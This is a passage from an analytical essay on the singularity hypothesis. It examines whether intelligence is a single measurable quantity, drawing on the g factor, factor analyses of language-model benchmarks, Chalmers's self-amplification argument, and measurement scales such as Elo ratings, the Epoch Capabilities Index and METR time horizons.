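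Squaring a test's loading gives the share of its variance (the spread in people's scores) that the factor explains. Here the shares are 64%, 49%, 36% and 25%, averaging about 44%. In real collections of tests, g usually explains 40% to 50% of the variance. The rest comes from narrower abilities, skills specific to one test, and measurement error.

The result doesn't depend much on which tests researchers choose. In 2004, Wendy Johnson and colleagues compared three collections of tests by different psychologists, using the scores of 436 adults who had taken all three. The g factors from the three collections correlated almost perfectly.

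Chilson and Schwitzgebel's case is weakest where it relies on the psychologist Howard Gardner, who proposed in 1983 that people have several separate intelligences. In 2006, Beth Visser and colleagues gave 200 adults two tests for each of eight intelligences on Gardner's list. Most of the tests of language, reasoning and spatial ability loaded substantially on g, while musical and bodily skills were more independent of it.

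Human abilities tend to rise together, but only loosely. If two tests have a correlation of 0.5 and scores follow a bell curve, whichever of two people scores higher on one test will also score higher on the other about two times in three.

The factor also describes only differences between people. If everyone had the same scores, there would be no correlations and no g, however intelligent they all were. Finding g therefore doesn't show that each brain contains one general ability, or that the same factor would appear in other kinds of mind. In 2003, Louis Matzel and colleagues found a similar factor in mice, which explained 38% of the variance in how 56 animals performed on five learning tasks. But this factor only compares mice with other mice, so it doesn't help rank Kelly's parrot against his octopus.

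### How separate abilities could produce the same pattern

A general factor is only one possible explanation for positive correlations between test scores. If every correlation in a table is positive, every test has a positive loading on the leading component, whatever produced the correlations. Chalmers notes that the statistician Cosma Shalizi considers g a statistical artifact.

The psychologist Godfrey Thomson proposed an alternative in 1916. He supposed that the mind contains a very large number of small, independent processes, and that each test uses a random sample of them. Tests correlate because their samples overlap. Suppose there are 10,000 processes, of which vocabulary uses 6,400 and arithmetic 4,900. On average, the two samples share 3,136. If a score is the sum of the processes it uses, and all of them vary equally between people, the correlation is:

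3,136 ÷ √(6,400 × 4,900) = 0.56

This matches the correlation in the table, and if shape puzzles use 3,600 processes and digit recall uses 2,500, the model reproduces all the other correlations too. The data therefore fit a mind with either one general ability or 10,000 separate ones.

In 2006, Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed another explanation, called mutualism, in which abilities begin separately and help one another to grow. A child with a larger vocabulary finds it easier to follow a lesson in arithmetic, and practice in arithmetic may make some kinds of reading easier. In a simple version with two abilities, each one eventually reaches this level:

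final level = its own limit + m × final level of the other ability

The limits come from genes and circumstances, and m is how strongly each skill helps the other. Suppose that m is 0.25 and a child's limits are 90 for vocabulary and 60 for arithmetic. Vocabulary then reaches 112 and arithmetic 88, since 90 + 0.25 × 88 = 112 and 60 + 0.25 × 112 = 88. If the two limits are uncorrelated across children and vary by the same amount, the final levels still have a correlation of about 0.47.

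These explanations predict similar correlations but different results when someone improves an ability. If g is a real cause, raising it improves everything that depends on it. In Thomson's model, improving the processes that only arithmetic uses does not improve vocabulary. In the mutualism example, raising the limit for arithmetic by 10 raises arithmetic by 10.7 and vocabulary by 2.7.

An intelligence explosion depends on what happens when someone improves a system, and correlations between test scores are poor evidence of this, even in humans. Scores on tests of working memory, the ability to keep several things in mind at once, correlate well with scores on tests of reasoning. But when Monica Melby-Lervåg and colleagues combined the results of many training experiments in 2016, they found that practice improved scores on working-memory tests similar to the training tasks, and found no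 convincing evidence that it improved reasoning.

### Common factors in language models

Researchers have applied the same statistics to language models, treating each model as a person and each benchmark as a mental test. In a 2023 preprint, David Ilić analysed 1,232 models from one public leaderboard and 88 from another, and found a single factor that explained 85% of the variance. In 2024, Ilić and Gilles Gignac studied 591 models on 12 tests chosen to resemble tests of human reasoning, knowledge, reading and mathematics. They found positive correlations between the tests and again found a general factor, along with a narrower factor for knowledge and reading.

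In other analyses, too, a few dimensions capture most of the differences between models' scores. In 2024, Yangjun Ruan and colleagues studied 77 models from 21 families and found that one component explained nearly 80% of the variance in benchmark scores, and three explained about 97%. In a 2025 paper, Alex Kipnis and colleagues used more than 5,000 models and six benchmarks, and found that a single factor had a correlation of 0.94 with the models' total scores.

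Some studies have found more than a single general factor. In 2023, Ryan Burnell and colleagues analysed the results of 29 models on 27 tasks and concluded that three factors described the results better than one: reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling. In November 2025, the research group Epoch AI reported that its benchmark scores mostly reflected general capability. It also found a second component, which it called "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models scored highest on it. Models that scored high on this component were good at long tasks on a computer but weaker at vision and mathematics.

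The general factor therefore seems to explain more of the variance among language models than among people. This is probably because the samples contain models of very different sizes and ages, rather than because machine intelligence is closer to a single quantity than human intelligence is.

Among children between 5 and 12, taller ones read better, because height and reading ability both increase with age. Similarly, a language model with more parameters and training text is usually better at law, chemistry and translation. A sample of models from tiny to huge resembles a sample of people from toddlers to adults, in which almost all abilities would rise together. Psychologists usually compare people of similar ages, which removes most of this effect.

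Two findings support this explanation. Ruan and colleagues found that within a family of models, general capability rises steadily with the logarithm of training compute. Ilić and Gignac found that larger models scored higher on the general factor, with diminishing returns. In Ilić's preprint, however, the correlation between size and the factor was only 0.49, so size accounted for about a quarter of the variance. But the number of parameters is a crude measure of scale, because two models of the same size may have learned from very different amounts of data.

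Shared training could also produce a common factor. Many models on public leaderboards are modified versions of the same few originals, so 5,000 models provide much less independent evidence than 5,000 people. Developers also prepare their models for the same popular benchmarks. A company that spends more on this preparation may raise its models' scores on all of them without improving any general ability.

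The factor can still be useful. If scaling up a model improves nearly everything it does, then changing one variable raises many abilities, whatever the result is called. But correlations due to scale don't show that all the abilities would rise in a software-only intelligence explosion, in which the supply of chips stays about the same.

### Uneven profiles

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues began with the differences between abilities instead. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), they define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and skill of a well-educated adult. They take ten broad abilities from the leading theory of human test scores and give each a weight of 10%. These are the results for two models, as a percentage of the adult standard:

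| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 80 | 90 |
| Reading and writing | 60 | 100 |
| Mathematics | 40 | 100 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 70 |
| Working memory | 20 | 40 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 40 | 40 |
| Vision | 0 | 40 |
| Hearing | 0 | 60 |
| Speed | 30 | 30 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The total for GPT-5 depends heavily on giving each ability equal weight. It would be 100% if only mathematics counted and 0% if only the storage of long-term memories counted. The scores also stop at 100%, so they don't show when a model is far better than an educated adult at something. A capability profile, which lists the scores without a total, needs no weights, but its scores still stop at 100%.

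Models released since GPT-5 (August 2025) have stronger results but can also be uneven. Claude Opus 5, for example, solved nearly all of ARC-AGI-1 but scored less than a third on ARC-AGI-3, although both test how well a system handles unfamiliar problems.

These profiles are compatible with a strong general factor. Suppose three models score 40, 60 and 80 in mathematics, and 4, 6 and 8 in memory. The correlation is perfect, so one factor explains all the differences between the models, yet every model scores ten times as high in mathematics as in memory. Factor analysis compares models with one another, while Hendrycks and colleagues compare each model with people. A single score could therefore rank AI systems correctly and still mislead us about how any of them compares with humans.

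Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to remain "strange intelligence", with superhuman strengths alongside mistakes that few people would make. Image classifiers, for example, can label photographs reliably in a wide range of conditions but confuse a strawberry with a toy poodle. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that such mistakes don't prove a system entirely unintelligent, as critics sometimes claim, because people are subject to optical illusions that would look just as ridiculous to a mind that didn't share them. By the same reasoning, we can infer little about a machine's other abilities from an excellent IQ score. IQ scores correlate with many other skills in people, but we can't assume that they do in a system with a different design.

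If AI's abilities are uneven, we may never see a stage at which it is roughly like a person. The philosopher Susan Schneider gives this warning, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel develop her argument. Suppose a system needs to match people at ten abilities, and it passes them at nine before it reaches their level at the tenth. By the time it is at least human-level in all ten, it may already be far above humans in most. The step from AI to AI+ in Chalmers's argument could then be very short, even without self-improvement.

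### Ranking systems without a single scale

The absence of a single scale doesn't make every comparison meaningless. Here are three imaginary systems:

| System | Programming | Science | Diplomacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 80 | 40 |
| B | 70 | 60 | 30 |
| C | 60 | 85 | 50 |

A is better than B at everything, so anyone who cares about these three abilities should rank A higher, however much weight they give to each. This ranking doesn't need numerical scores, only knowledge of which system is better at each ability. The ranking of A and C depends on the weights, because A is better at programming and C is better at the other two. With equal weights A leads by 210 to 195, but if diplomacy counts three times as much as each of the others, C leads by 295 to 290. The ranking of B and C also depends on the weights.

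The more abilities we compare, the less often one system is better than another at all of them. If abilities were independent, one of two random systems would be better at every ability a quarter of the time with three abilities, but only once in 512 cases with ten. Positive correlations between abilities make such complete superiority much more common. GPT-5, for example, equals or beats GPT-4 on all ten abilities in the previous table.

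So "smarter than humans" can be meaningful, contrary to Kelly's claim. A system that did better than the best human at programming, science, diplomacy and every other cognitive task would be smarter than humans on any reasonable weighting of those tasks. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence comes close to this, though someone still has to decide which domains are "of interest" and how many exceptions "virtually all" allows. A system that failed only at one minor task, such as remembering where acorns are buried, would presumably qualify.

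If two superintelligences were better at different things, we might not be able to rank them by intelligence. Definitions that specify how far a machine surpasses people, such as Chalmers's, which uses a comparison with mice, need a single scale.

Daniel Dennett objected that any measure of intelligence humans devise will be centred on humans and will therefore distort what it measures. Chalmers replied that even a human-centred measure captures something people care about, so an intelligence explosion on that measure would still be enormously important. His reply works equally well for a list of abilities. People can ask whether machines will surpass them in science, strategy and persuasion even if the list would not be fair to other species.

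Kelly also makes an engineering argument that no system can be the best at everything, because improving one ability means giving up some of another. He notes that the industrial revolution produced machines that beat people at every physical task, but no single machine beats an average person at everything physical that person can do. Chilson and Schwitzgebel likewise expect people to keep some advantages as long as human minds and AI systems have different designs.

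Kelly's trade-offs apply most clearly when resources are fixed. A system with more memory, more computation or better algorithms can improve at everything at once, as a modern phone is a better calculator, map and music player than the separate devices of 1990. A superintelligence also only has to beat people, not every specialised machine, and there is little reason to think that human abilities are all close to the best that a single system can combine. No single machine beats people at all physical tasks, which is better evidence for Kelly, but nobody has had much reason to build one.

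### Chalmers's argument without intelligence

Chalmers anticipated the objection and restated his argument without the word "intelligence". In this version, a machine needs some capacity, G, that helps it create systems with more of G. People might care about another capacity, H, such as scientific ability. If G explodes and H rises with it, H explodes too.

He makes this precise by assuming that each capacity has a measure that gives every system a positive number. A system's G′ is the highest level of G it can create in another system. If G is programming ability, a laboratory that scores 100 and can build a machine that scores at most 110 has a G of 100 and a G′ of 110.

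G is self-amplifying, starting from us, if it meets two conditions:

- We can create a system with more G than we have.
- Among the systems that follow, whenever one has more G than another, its G′ is higher by at least the same ratio.

If the first machine has 1.1 times our level of G, its G′ is at least 1.1 times ours. Our G′ is at least 110, so the machine's is at least 121, and it can build a successor at that level. That successor can build one at 133, and the series continues for as long as the second condition holds.

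Chalmers requires only that G "loosely tracks" H, meaning that for any level of H, however high, some level of G guarantees it. H can therefore rise more slowly than G. Suppose that a hundredfold rise in scientific ability needs a thousandfold rise in programming ability. If programming ability improves by 10% each generation, it rises a hundredfold in 49 generations and a thousandfold in 73, so scientific ability takes 73 generations to rise a hundredfold. Skill at noughts and crosses could not keep rising in this way, because it has a ceiling.

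Chalmers then weakens the conditions further. The two relations need to hold for only one type of system, if systems of that type can keep building better ones, and only until the capacities far exceed human levels. G could even be two or more capacities that amplify one another, so that a rise in all of them leads to a further rise in each.

H doesn't have to rise in the same systems as G either. Better designers need only be able to build other systems with more of H. Chalmers uses happiness as an example: he sees little reason to think that a brilliant designer would be happy, but finds it somewhat more plausible that it could create happy systems if it chose to.

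This reply removes the need for a general factor. But where the original argument assumed proportionate gains in intelligence, the new one assumes proportionate gains in G, which is still an empirical claim and still requires a scale on which ratios are meaningful. The conclusion is also narrower. To show that there will be superintelligence, Chalmers would need to show that increasing G improves nearly every human ability, and each of these links needs its own evidence.

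A 2009 post on the philosophy blog Rationally Speaking criticized an early version of the argument, which Chalmers had presented in a talk, for treating G as an unspecified quantity linked to an unspecified set of capacities by an unspecified mathematical function. The 2010 paper answers part of this criticism by defining the links, and it suggests programming ability for G and some kind of reasoning for H. The argument shows what would be enough for an explosion, but the paper offers little evidence that any actual capacity meets the definition.

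### Whether skill at AI research amplifies itself

The obvious candidate for G is skill at AI research. It fits the argument better than programming ability does, because it includes everything that goes into making a better system. The Huxley-Gödel Machine paper points out that a system that programs well may still produce poor successors.

It doesn't yet clearly meet the first condition. Claude's growing share of the research at Anthropic doesn't show that it is a better AI researcher than the people who built it, and AI agents have so far added little to the NanoGPT speedrun.

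The evidence on the second condition is even weaker. The Darwin Gödel Machine's later agents were probably better than the first at producing improvements, but nothing shows that the gains were proportionate. Cunningham and colleagues' estimate for laboratories where people and AI work together fell below the threshold for acceleration, but it is too uncertain to settle the question.

AI research may not be a single capacity either. Some of Field and colleagues' interviewees thought that having ideas and carrying them out were separate skills. Chalmers allows for several capacities that amplify one another, but this addresses the problem only if they all rise. If an AI writes code a hundred times as fast as people but can't tell which experiments are worth running, the judgement of its human colleagues will limit how fast it can build a successor.

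The economic models of self-improvement avoid some of these difficulties by tracking the efficiency of AI software. As Ord notes, they therefore don't need to measure intelligence. This measure also gives G a scale on which "twice as much" has an obvious meaning.

The drawback is that H becomes harder to reach, because extra copies of an artificial researcher have no abilities that the original lacked. The copies would have to create new abilities through their work, so the argument again depends on whether skill at AI research can produce them.

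### Whether other abilities would follow

Improvement at AI research could transfer to other abilities, if whatever makes a system better at research also makes it better at science or negotiation. The general factor in language models comes from correlations across models that differ in scale and training, so it doesn't show what happens to a single model's other abilities when it gets better at one thing.

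Experiments that train a model on a single subject are more direct. In 2025, Maggie Huan and colleagues tested more than 20 openly available models trained to reason better, and found that most of those that had improved at mathematics had improved little at other kinds of task. They then trained copies of one model on mathematics alone, using different methods. Copies that practised by trial and error, with a reward for correct answers, also got better at tasks outside mathematics, while copies that imitated worked solutions often got worse at them. So training one ability can improve others, but this depends on the training method.

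Even successful transfer may be uneven. Longer reasoning helped OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, most on tasks with many steps to get right. OpenAI reported when it introduced the model in September 2024 that human judges strongly preferred its answers to GPT-4o's in programming, mathematics and data analysis, but not in some writing tasks.

An AI could also build other systems that have the abilities it lacks. Chalmers suspects that design skill will correlate more strongly with the capacity to create other abilities than with having them. That seems right, since DeepMind's researchers built a program that plays Go far better than they do.

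But builders also need something for a system to learn from. Go has exact rules, so a program can play millions of games against itself, and the rules determine who won each one. AlphaFold learned from a public collection of more than 100,000 protein structures, which biologists had spent decades determining by experiment. A better AI researcher might have needed fewer examples, but would still have needed some. Abilities such as diplomacy or running a company have no comparable collection of right answers, and each real attempt can take months or years.

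The abilities most likely to follow are therefore those that, like AI research, have quick and reliable tests of success. Mathematics, programming and much of computer security fit this description. Experimental biology fits it less well, and long-term political judgement hardly fits it at all. A system with this mix of abilities might not be a superintelligence, because people would still be better than it in several important domains. It could still change the world a great deal, since breaking into computers or designing a weapon doesn't require diplomatic skill.

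## Whether amounts of intelligence have a unit

Even if everyone agreed on how to rank AI systems by intelligence, the ranking would not show how far apart they were, just as the finishing order of a race does not show the winner's margin. The singularity hypothesis usually depends on these distances as well as the order, since both the proportionality thesis and thresholds such as "a thousand times the human level" involve them. A common objection is that statements about these distances are meaningless because intelligence has no unit.

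### Three kinds of scale

An ordinal scale gives only an order, like places in a race. On an interval scale, equal differences stand for equal amounts, but the zero is arbitrary. The rise from 10°C to 20°C equals the rise from 20°C to 30°C, but 20°C isn't twice as hot as 10°C, since the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68° and 50°. A ratio scale also has a true zero, so multiples make sense. Someone who takes 20 seconds to run 100 metres is about half as fast as a professional sprinter, whether we measure speed in metres per second or miles per hour.

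We need only a ranking to say that a machine is more intelligent than any human. We need an interval scale to say that progress is speeding up, because that compares this year's gain with last year's. "Twice as intelligent" and "growing exponentially" need a ratio scale. Thorstad distinguishes relative growth, in which going from 1 to 2 is as fast as going from 2 to 4, from absolute growth, in which going from 1 to 2 is as fast as going from 2 to 3. Relative growth is meaningful only on a scale with a true zero, and exponential growth accelerates only in the absolute sense.

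IQ is closer to an ordinal scale than an interval one. Test designers traditionally rank people by their raw scores, then fit the ranks to a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, points out that the designers could have set the average at 0, which would make anyone above average "infinitely" more intelligent than the average person. The equal spacing between scores is also a convention. Someone who goes from 85 to 100 overtakes about 34% of the population, while someone who goes from 130 to 145 overtakes about 2%. Both gain 15 points, but nothing in the test shows that they gain equal amounts of intelligence.

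### Chess ratings

Chess players use Elo ratings, which predict results from the difference between two players' ratings. Leaving out draws, the formula is:

odds that A beats B = 10^((A's rating − B's rating) ÷ 400)

Suppose a chess program improves from 2000 to 2400 to 2800 while its opponent stays at 2000:

| Program's rating | Odds of winning | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
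| 2400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 2800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |

If each step takes five years, progress is linear in rating and exponential in odds. The percentage of games won rises more slowly over time, first by 41 percentage points and then by 8.

Ord considers the odds more fundamental. Elo ratings are logarithms of a quantity called Bradley–Terry strength, and the odds between two players are the ratio of their strengths. A player with zero strength would always lose, so strength is measured on a ratio scale. A player who is "ten times as strong" as another has ten times the odds of beating any given opponent.

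The odds of winning depend on the contest as well as on the players. A player who wins 60% of single games wins about 73% of best-of-nine matches, which raises the odds from 1.5 to about 2.75 without any change in skill. The best chess engines no longer lose to people, yet few of us would call them infinitely better at chess. They win partly by finding superhuman moves, but more by never making the clear mistakes that lose games.

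Outside games, it is even less clear that odds measure ability. If one pupil gets six out of ten mathematics questions right and another gets four, the first has 1.5 times the score and 2.25 times the odds of a correct answer, but neither ratio shows how many times better that pupil is at mathematics.

### Thorstad's computers

Thorstad argues that intelligence grows more slowly than computing power, because performance at chess, Go and other tasks has risen at best linearly. He invites supporters of the singularity hypothesis to name a plausible measure that rises exponentially, and says that none has done so. Bradley–Terry strength is such a measure for chess and Go. But it is a weak reply to Thorstad, because anyone can turn a steadily rising score into an exponential by raising 10 to the power of the score. We can't infer how intelligence grows from either curve unless we have a reason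 to prefer one scale.

Thorstad's other example is the number of transistors on the best chips, which rose 33-million-fold, from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. Computers in 2022 would be about 5,700 times as intelligent as in 1972 if intelligence grew with the square root of this number, but only about three times as intelligent if it grew with the logarithm. Thorstad asks anyone who thinks intelligence grew in proportion to the number of transistors to explain what "intelligence" then means, and why a machine with so much more of it should be proportionately better at designing machines.

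That request is fair, but Thorstad's next step is mistaken. He says that if intelligence grows less than proportionally with computing capacity, exponential growth in intelligence would require capacity to grow faster than exponentially. But suppose intelligence grows as the square root of capacity. If capacity doubles every two years, intelligence doubles every four, which is still exponential growth. Thorstad's conclusion requires intelligence to grow much more slowly with capacity than a square root does, for example as a logarithm. The straight lines for chess and Go can't establish this, because the ratings are already logarithms.

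### What survives a change of scale

Ord's reply is that one important question has the same answer on many scales. Suppose that a measure A has a finite-time singularity at time 1. The table compares it with its logarithm and with a measure that can't exceed 1:

| Time | A | Logarithm of A (base 10) | A ÷ (1 + A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1 | 0.91 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 2 | 0.99 |
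| 0.999 | 1,000 | 3 | 0.999 |
| 1 | infinite | infinite | 1 |

The logarithm of a measure A rises much more slowly than A, but both become infinite at the same moment. Ord calls two measures "similar" if each grows without bound whenever the other does. Researchers looking for a finite-time singularity therefore don't have to choose between a measure and its logarithm.

They do have to choose a scale to know whether growth is exponential, since the logarithm of an exponential is a straight line. Ord's result therefore helps least with the more practical question of how fast machines will improve, because whether progress looks steady or explosive over any finite range still depends on the scale.

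The last column of the table shows another limit. A bounded measure isn't similar to an unbounded one, so A can have a singularity while the bounded measure only approaches its maximum. Ord's example is computational efficiency, which could become infinite while a system remained worse than people at some kinds of work. Even with unlimited computing power, today's training methods might not produce a system that succeeds in fields where no program can reliably score the answers.

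Ord borrows a distinction from physics to describe such cases. In 1916, Karl Schwarzschild published a description of a black hole in which a quantity became infinite at the event horizon. Physicists took decades to establish that this was a coordinate singularity, an artefact of the coordinates he used. The singularity at the centre of the black hole remains in all coordinates.

Mean time between failures, a standard measure in engineering, can have a coordinate singularity too. Suppose an AI system fails at 10% of its tasks, and engineers reduce this by one percentage point a month:

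| Month | Tasks completed correctly | Average tasks per failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10 |
| 5 | 95% | 20 |
| 9 | 99% | 100 |
| 9.9 | 99.9% | 1,000 |
| 10 | 100% | infinite |

Reliability rises at a constant rate until it reaches 100%, although the last column looks like an intelligence explosion. Perfect reliability is hard to achieve in practice, but it is not paradoxical. The system would still be unable to do any task outside the set.

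### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index, used earlier to estimate the strength of the self-improvement loop, combines scores from Epoch AI's collection of 41 benchmarks. It assigns each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, and chooses the values that best predict the scores:

odds of a correct answer = e^(slope × (capability − difficulty))

This is close to the Elo formula, with the benchmark as the opponent. If each year's progress triples a model's odds on some benchmark, its score might rise from 25% to 50%, 75% and 90% in successive years, while its index goes up by the same number of points each year. A constant yearly gain on the index therefore means that the odds on any given benchmark multiply by a constant factor, not that intelligence grows by a constant amount.

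Epoch AI presents the index as an interval scale, on which a gain from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, but because the scale's zero is arbitrary, this doesn't mean GPT-5 is 15% more capable. An earlier version of the scale gave GPT-5 a score of 2.7.

The intervals are less reliable than they look because they depend on the formula. If Epoch had assumed that scores rise in a straight line between 0% and 100%, the step from 75% to 90% in the example would be smaller than the step from 50% to 75%. According to *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, this alternative fits the data almost as well. The broad trend would be much the same, but comparisons between particular gains could change.

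New benchmarks can also distort the scale. Those released since 2024 separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older benchmarks do, and many test the mathematics, coding and step-by-step reasoning that newer models excel at. The essay suggests that this could explain why the index began to rise faster in 2024, though it calls the evidence far from conclusive.

A more recent finding depends on the same intervals. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes an 11-week investigation by METR, published in November 2026, which found that Anthropic's models had gained points on the company's version of the index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). This comparison doesn't require a true zero, but it does require a point to represent as much progress at the top of the scale as lower down. If each recent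 point represented half as much, the acceleration would vanish. The confidence interval presumably doesn't cover this possibility, which concerns the scale rather than the data.

### METR's time horizons

METR's time horizon measures AI models in a familiar unit, the time a task takes human experts. METR predicts that a model with a 50% time horizon of two hours will succeed half the time at tasks that take experts two hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled people to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then fits a curve to the model's success rate on tasks of different lengths and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven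 months since 2019.

Hours form a ratio scale, so a doubling has a definite meaning: the model now succeeds half the time at tasks that take people twice as long. It doesn't mean that the model can work alone for twice as long, since AI agents usually finish a task several times as fast as people. A two-hour horizon also doesn't cover every task that takes people two hours. Most of METR's tasks are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and in a note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual work on a computer.

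A doubled horizon doesn't mean doubled intelligence either. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had 719. If capability were proportional to the horizon, this upgrade would be a bigger advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. The Forum essay suggests that the time people need rises exponentially with a task's difficulty, so a steady improvement in AI would appear as exponential growth in the horizon. It also finds that each additional 6% of tasks completed corresponds to about one doubling of the horizon, so the same results look linear on one scale and exponential on another, as with Elo ratings.

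The doublings may not even be equally hard for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 26 models' results on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI, but beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose with length. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

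METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the set of tasks it was using in mid-2026. To find the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs enough tasks that the model fails. If the model solves 60% of even the longest tasks, METR has to extrapolate to tasks longer than any in the set. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more (METR, 2026). *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) notes that even for Opus 4.6, with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. The human times also contain errors. In another note, METR (2026) says that correcting them might lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, but that it can't rule out anything from 0 to 60%.

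The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that if the human times were wrong by as much as people typically differ, the horizons could change by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The doubling time is therefore good evidence about METR's tasks, but it doesn't help us convert hours into intelligence.

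Ord compares the time horizon to mean time between failures. An infinite horizon would mean only that a system could do the kinds of task in the test perfectly, whatever their length. Such a system might still learn from examples less efficiently than people or lack their creativity. Ord also doubts that a rising horizon would make rounds of self-improvement much shorter, because the horizon measures task length rather than the system's speed.

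METR published an update in November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Models continued to improve exponentially in some areas but were weaker at tasks that require judgement. METR asked the models to design new tests for AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. So a system might score perfectly on tasks that a computer can check and still lack abilities that AI research requires.

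A horizon measured in real work would still be in hours, but its value and growth rate could be very different from METR's. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the length of research tasks AI could complete inside OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, faults METR's tasks as unrealistic, quoting METR's own acknowledgement that they involve no other agents and rarely penalize mistakes.

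### Money, speed and researchers

Price is another measure with a familiar unit. The amount people will pay for a system's work shows what that work is worth to them, which is often what they most want to know. But small differences in ability can bring large differences in income. The best footballers earn many times as much as ordinary professionals, but they don't run many times as fast. A task's price also may not show how hard the task is for AI. METR notes that on SWE-Lancer, a collection of paid programming jobs, the fee for a job did not predict how often a model succeeded, although fees should roughly follow the hours that engineers need.

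Speed is easy to measure, but running a model on more hardware can double its speed without improving its answers. Similarly, a new system that matches an old one with a tenth of the computation is ten times as efficient, but it may not be ten times as capable when both use the same amount of computation.

The number of researchers a system can replace seems more relevant to an intelligence explosion. In METR's investigation, Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model informally estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, but the rate of progress on the index had risen only 1.9-fold. Both figures could be right, because the bottlenecks and diminishing returns described earlier prevent a 12-fold gain in individual productivity from making the whole company improve its models 12 times as fast.

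Measuring intelligence in numbers of researchers also assumes that researchers are interchangeable. If no average physicist of 1915 would ever have discovered general relativity, then no number of them was equivalent to Einstein. The unit would fail for systems capable of such discoveries, which would be the most important ones to measure.

A better theory might eventually supply a unit. Early thermometers had a similar problem because mercury and alcohol expand slightly differently as they warm, which produced slightly different temperature scales. Physicists gradually improved their instruments and theories together until they had a scale with an absolute zero. The Forum essay expresses hope for similar progress in AI but argues that it is unlikely soon, because measures of AI disagree much more than thermometers did. For example, one measure can rise exponentially while another rises in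 a straight line.

Without a unit, people can still describe an intelligence explosion by ranking abilities and timing how quickly machines move up the ranking. If machines went from matching a typical AI researcher to outperforming the best human in every science within a month, that would be astonishingly fast, even if no one could say how many times more intelligent they had become. Arguing that an explosion will happen is harder without a unit, because the proportionality thesis is a claim about ratios.

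## Whether intelligence depends on its surroundings

Critics' third objection to the singularity hypothesis is that what a mind can do depends on its body, tools, data and society, so making one part of this system more intelligent need not make the whole more powerful. A machine that surpassed the best human at every science, for example, would still need laboratories to test its theories and factories to build its inventions. If the critics are right, machines could keep getting better at reasoning while the world changed at much the same pace as before.

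### Chollet's essay and Yudkowsky's reply

François Chollet made the best-known case for this objection in a November 2017 essay. He first titled it *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* and later changed "impossibility" to "implausibility". Eliezer Yudkowsky answered it passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

Chollet argues that brains are specialised for the lives their owners lead. He doubts that a human brain in an octopus's body would last more than a few days at the bottom of the sea, because it comes prepared for hands that grab and eyes on a moving head. He also cites the no-free-lunch theorem as proof that no intelligence is general. Yudkowsky replies that generality comes in degrees, and gives the example of four ways to predict how a coin will land:

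- One rule always gives heads a 73% chance. It is ideal for one kind of coin and poor for most others.
- Laplace's rule puts the chance of heads at (M + 1) ÷ (M + N + 2) after M heads and N tails. After 150 heads and 75 tails, that is about 67%. This rule learns any fixed bias but never notices a pattern.
- A person also notices when the coin keeps repeating heads, tails, tails.
- Solomonoff's predictor would find any pattern that a short enough program can produce.

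Each method works in more kinds of world than the one before, as long as the world has patterns. Yudkowsky accepts that any mind needs some experience of a new body or place. But it might need three days rather than three decades, and Chollet gives no reason to expect the longer period.

Chollet's next example is feral children, who grow up without human company and never acquire normal human abilities. Yudkowsky answers that evolution had no reason to prepare children for a life without other people, so their failure doesn't show how much of intelligence comes from culture. His counterexample is AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that taught itself Go in three days and surpassed everything human players had learned. But Go is unusual because a computer can simulate the program's whole environment. AlphaGo Zero shows that a machine can do without human culture where practice is quick and easy,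 but not whether it can do so elsewhere.

Chollet also argues that if brains determined power, people with extraordinary IQs would solve impossible problems and take over the world. He sees no evidence that someone with an IQ of 170 is more likely to have a great impact than someone with an IQ of 130, but there is some. A study that has followed mathematically gifted Americans for decades found that even within the top 1%, those with higher scores at 13 went on to obtain more patents and publish more research. Yudkowsky's main reply is that human brains are all much alike. Einstein's was not a hundred times larger than normal or ten thousand times faster, so we can learn little from his career about a machine that was. This seems right, but it also means that nobody can use Einstein to show how powerful such a machine would be.

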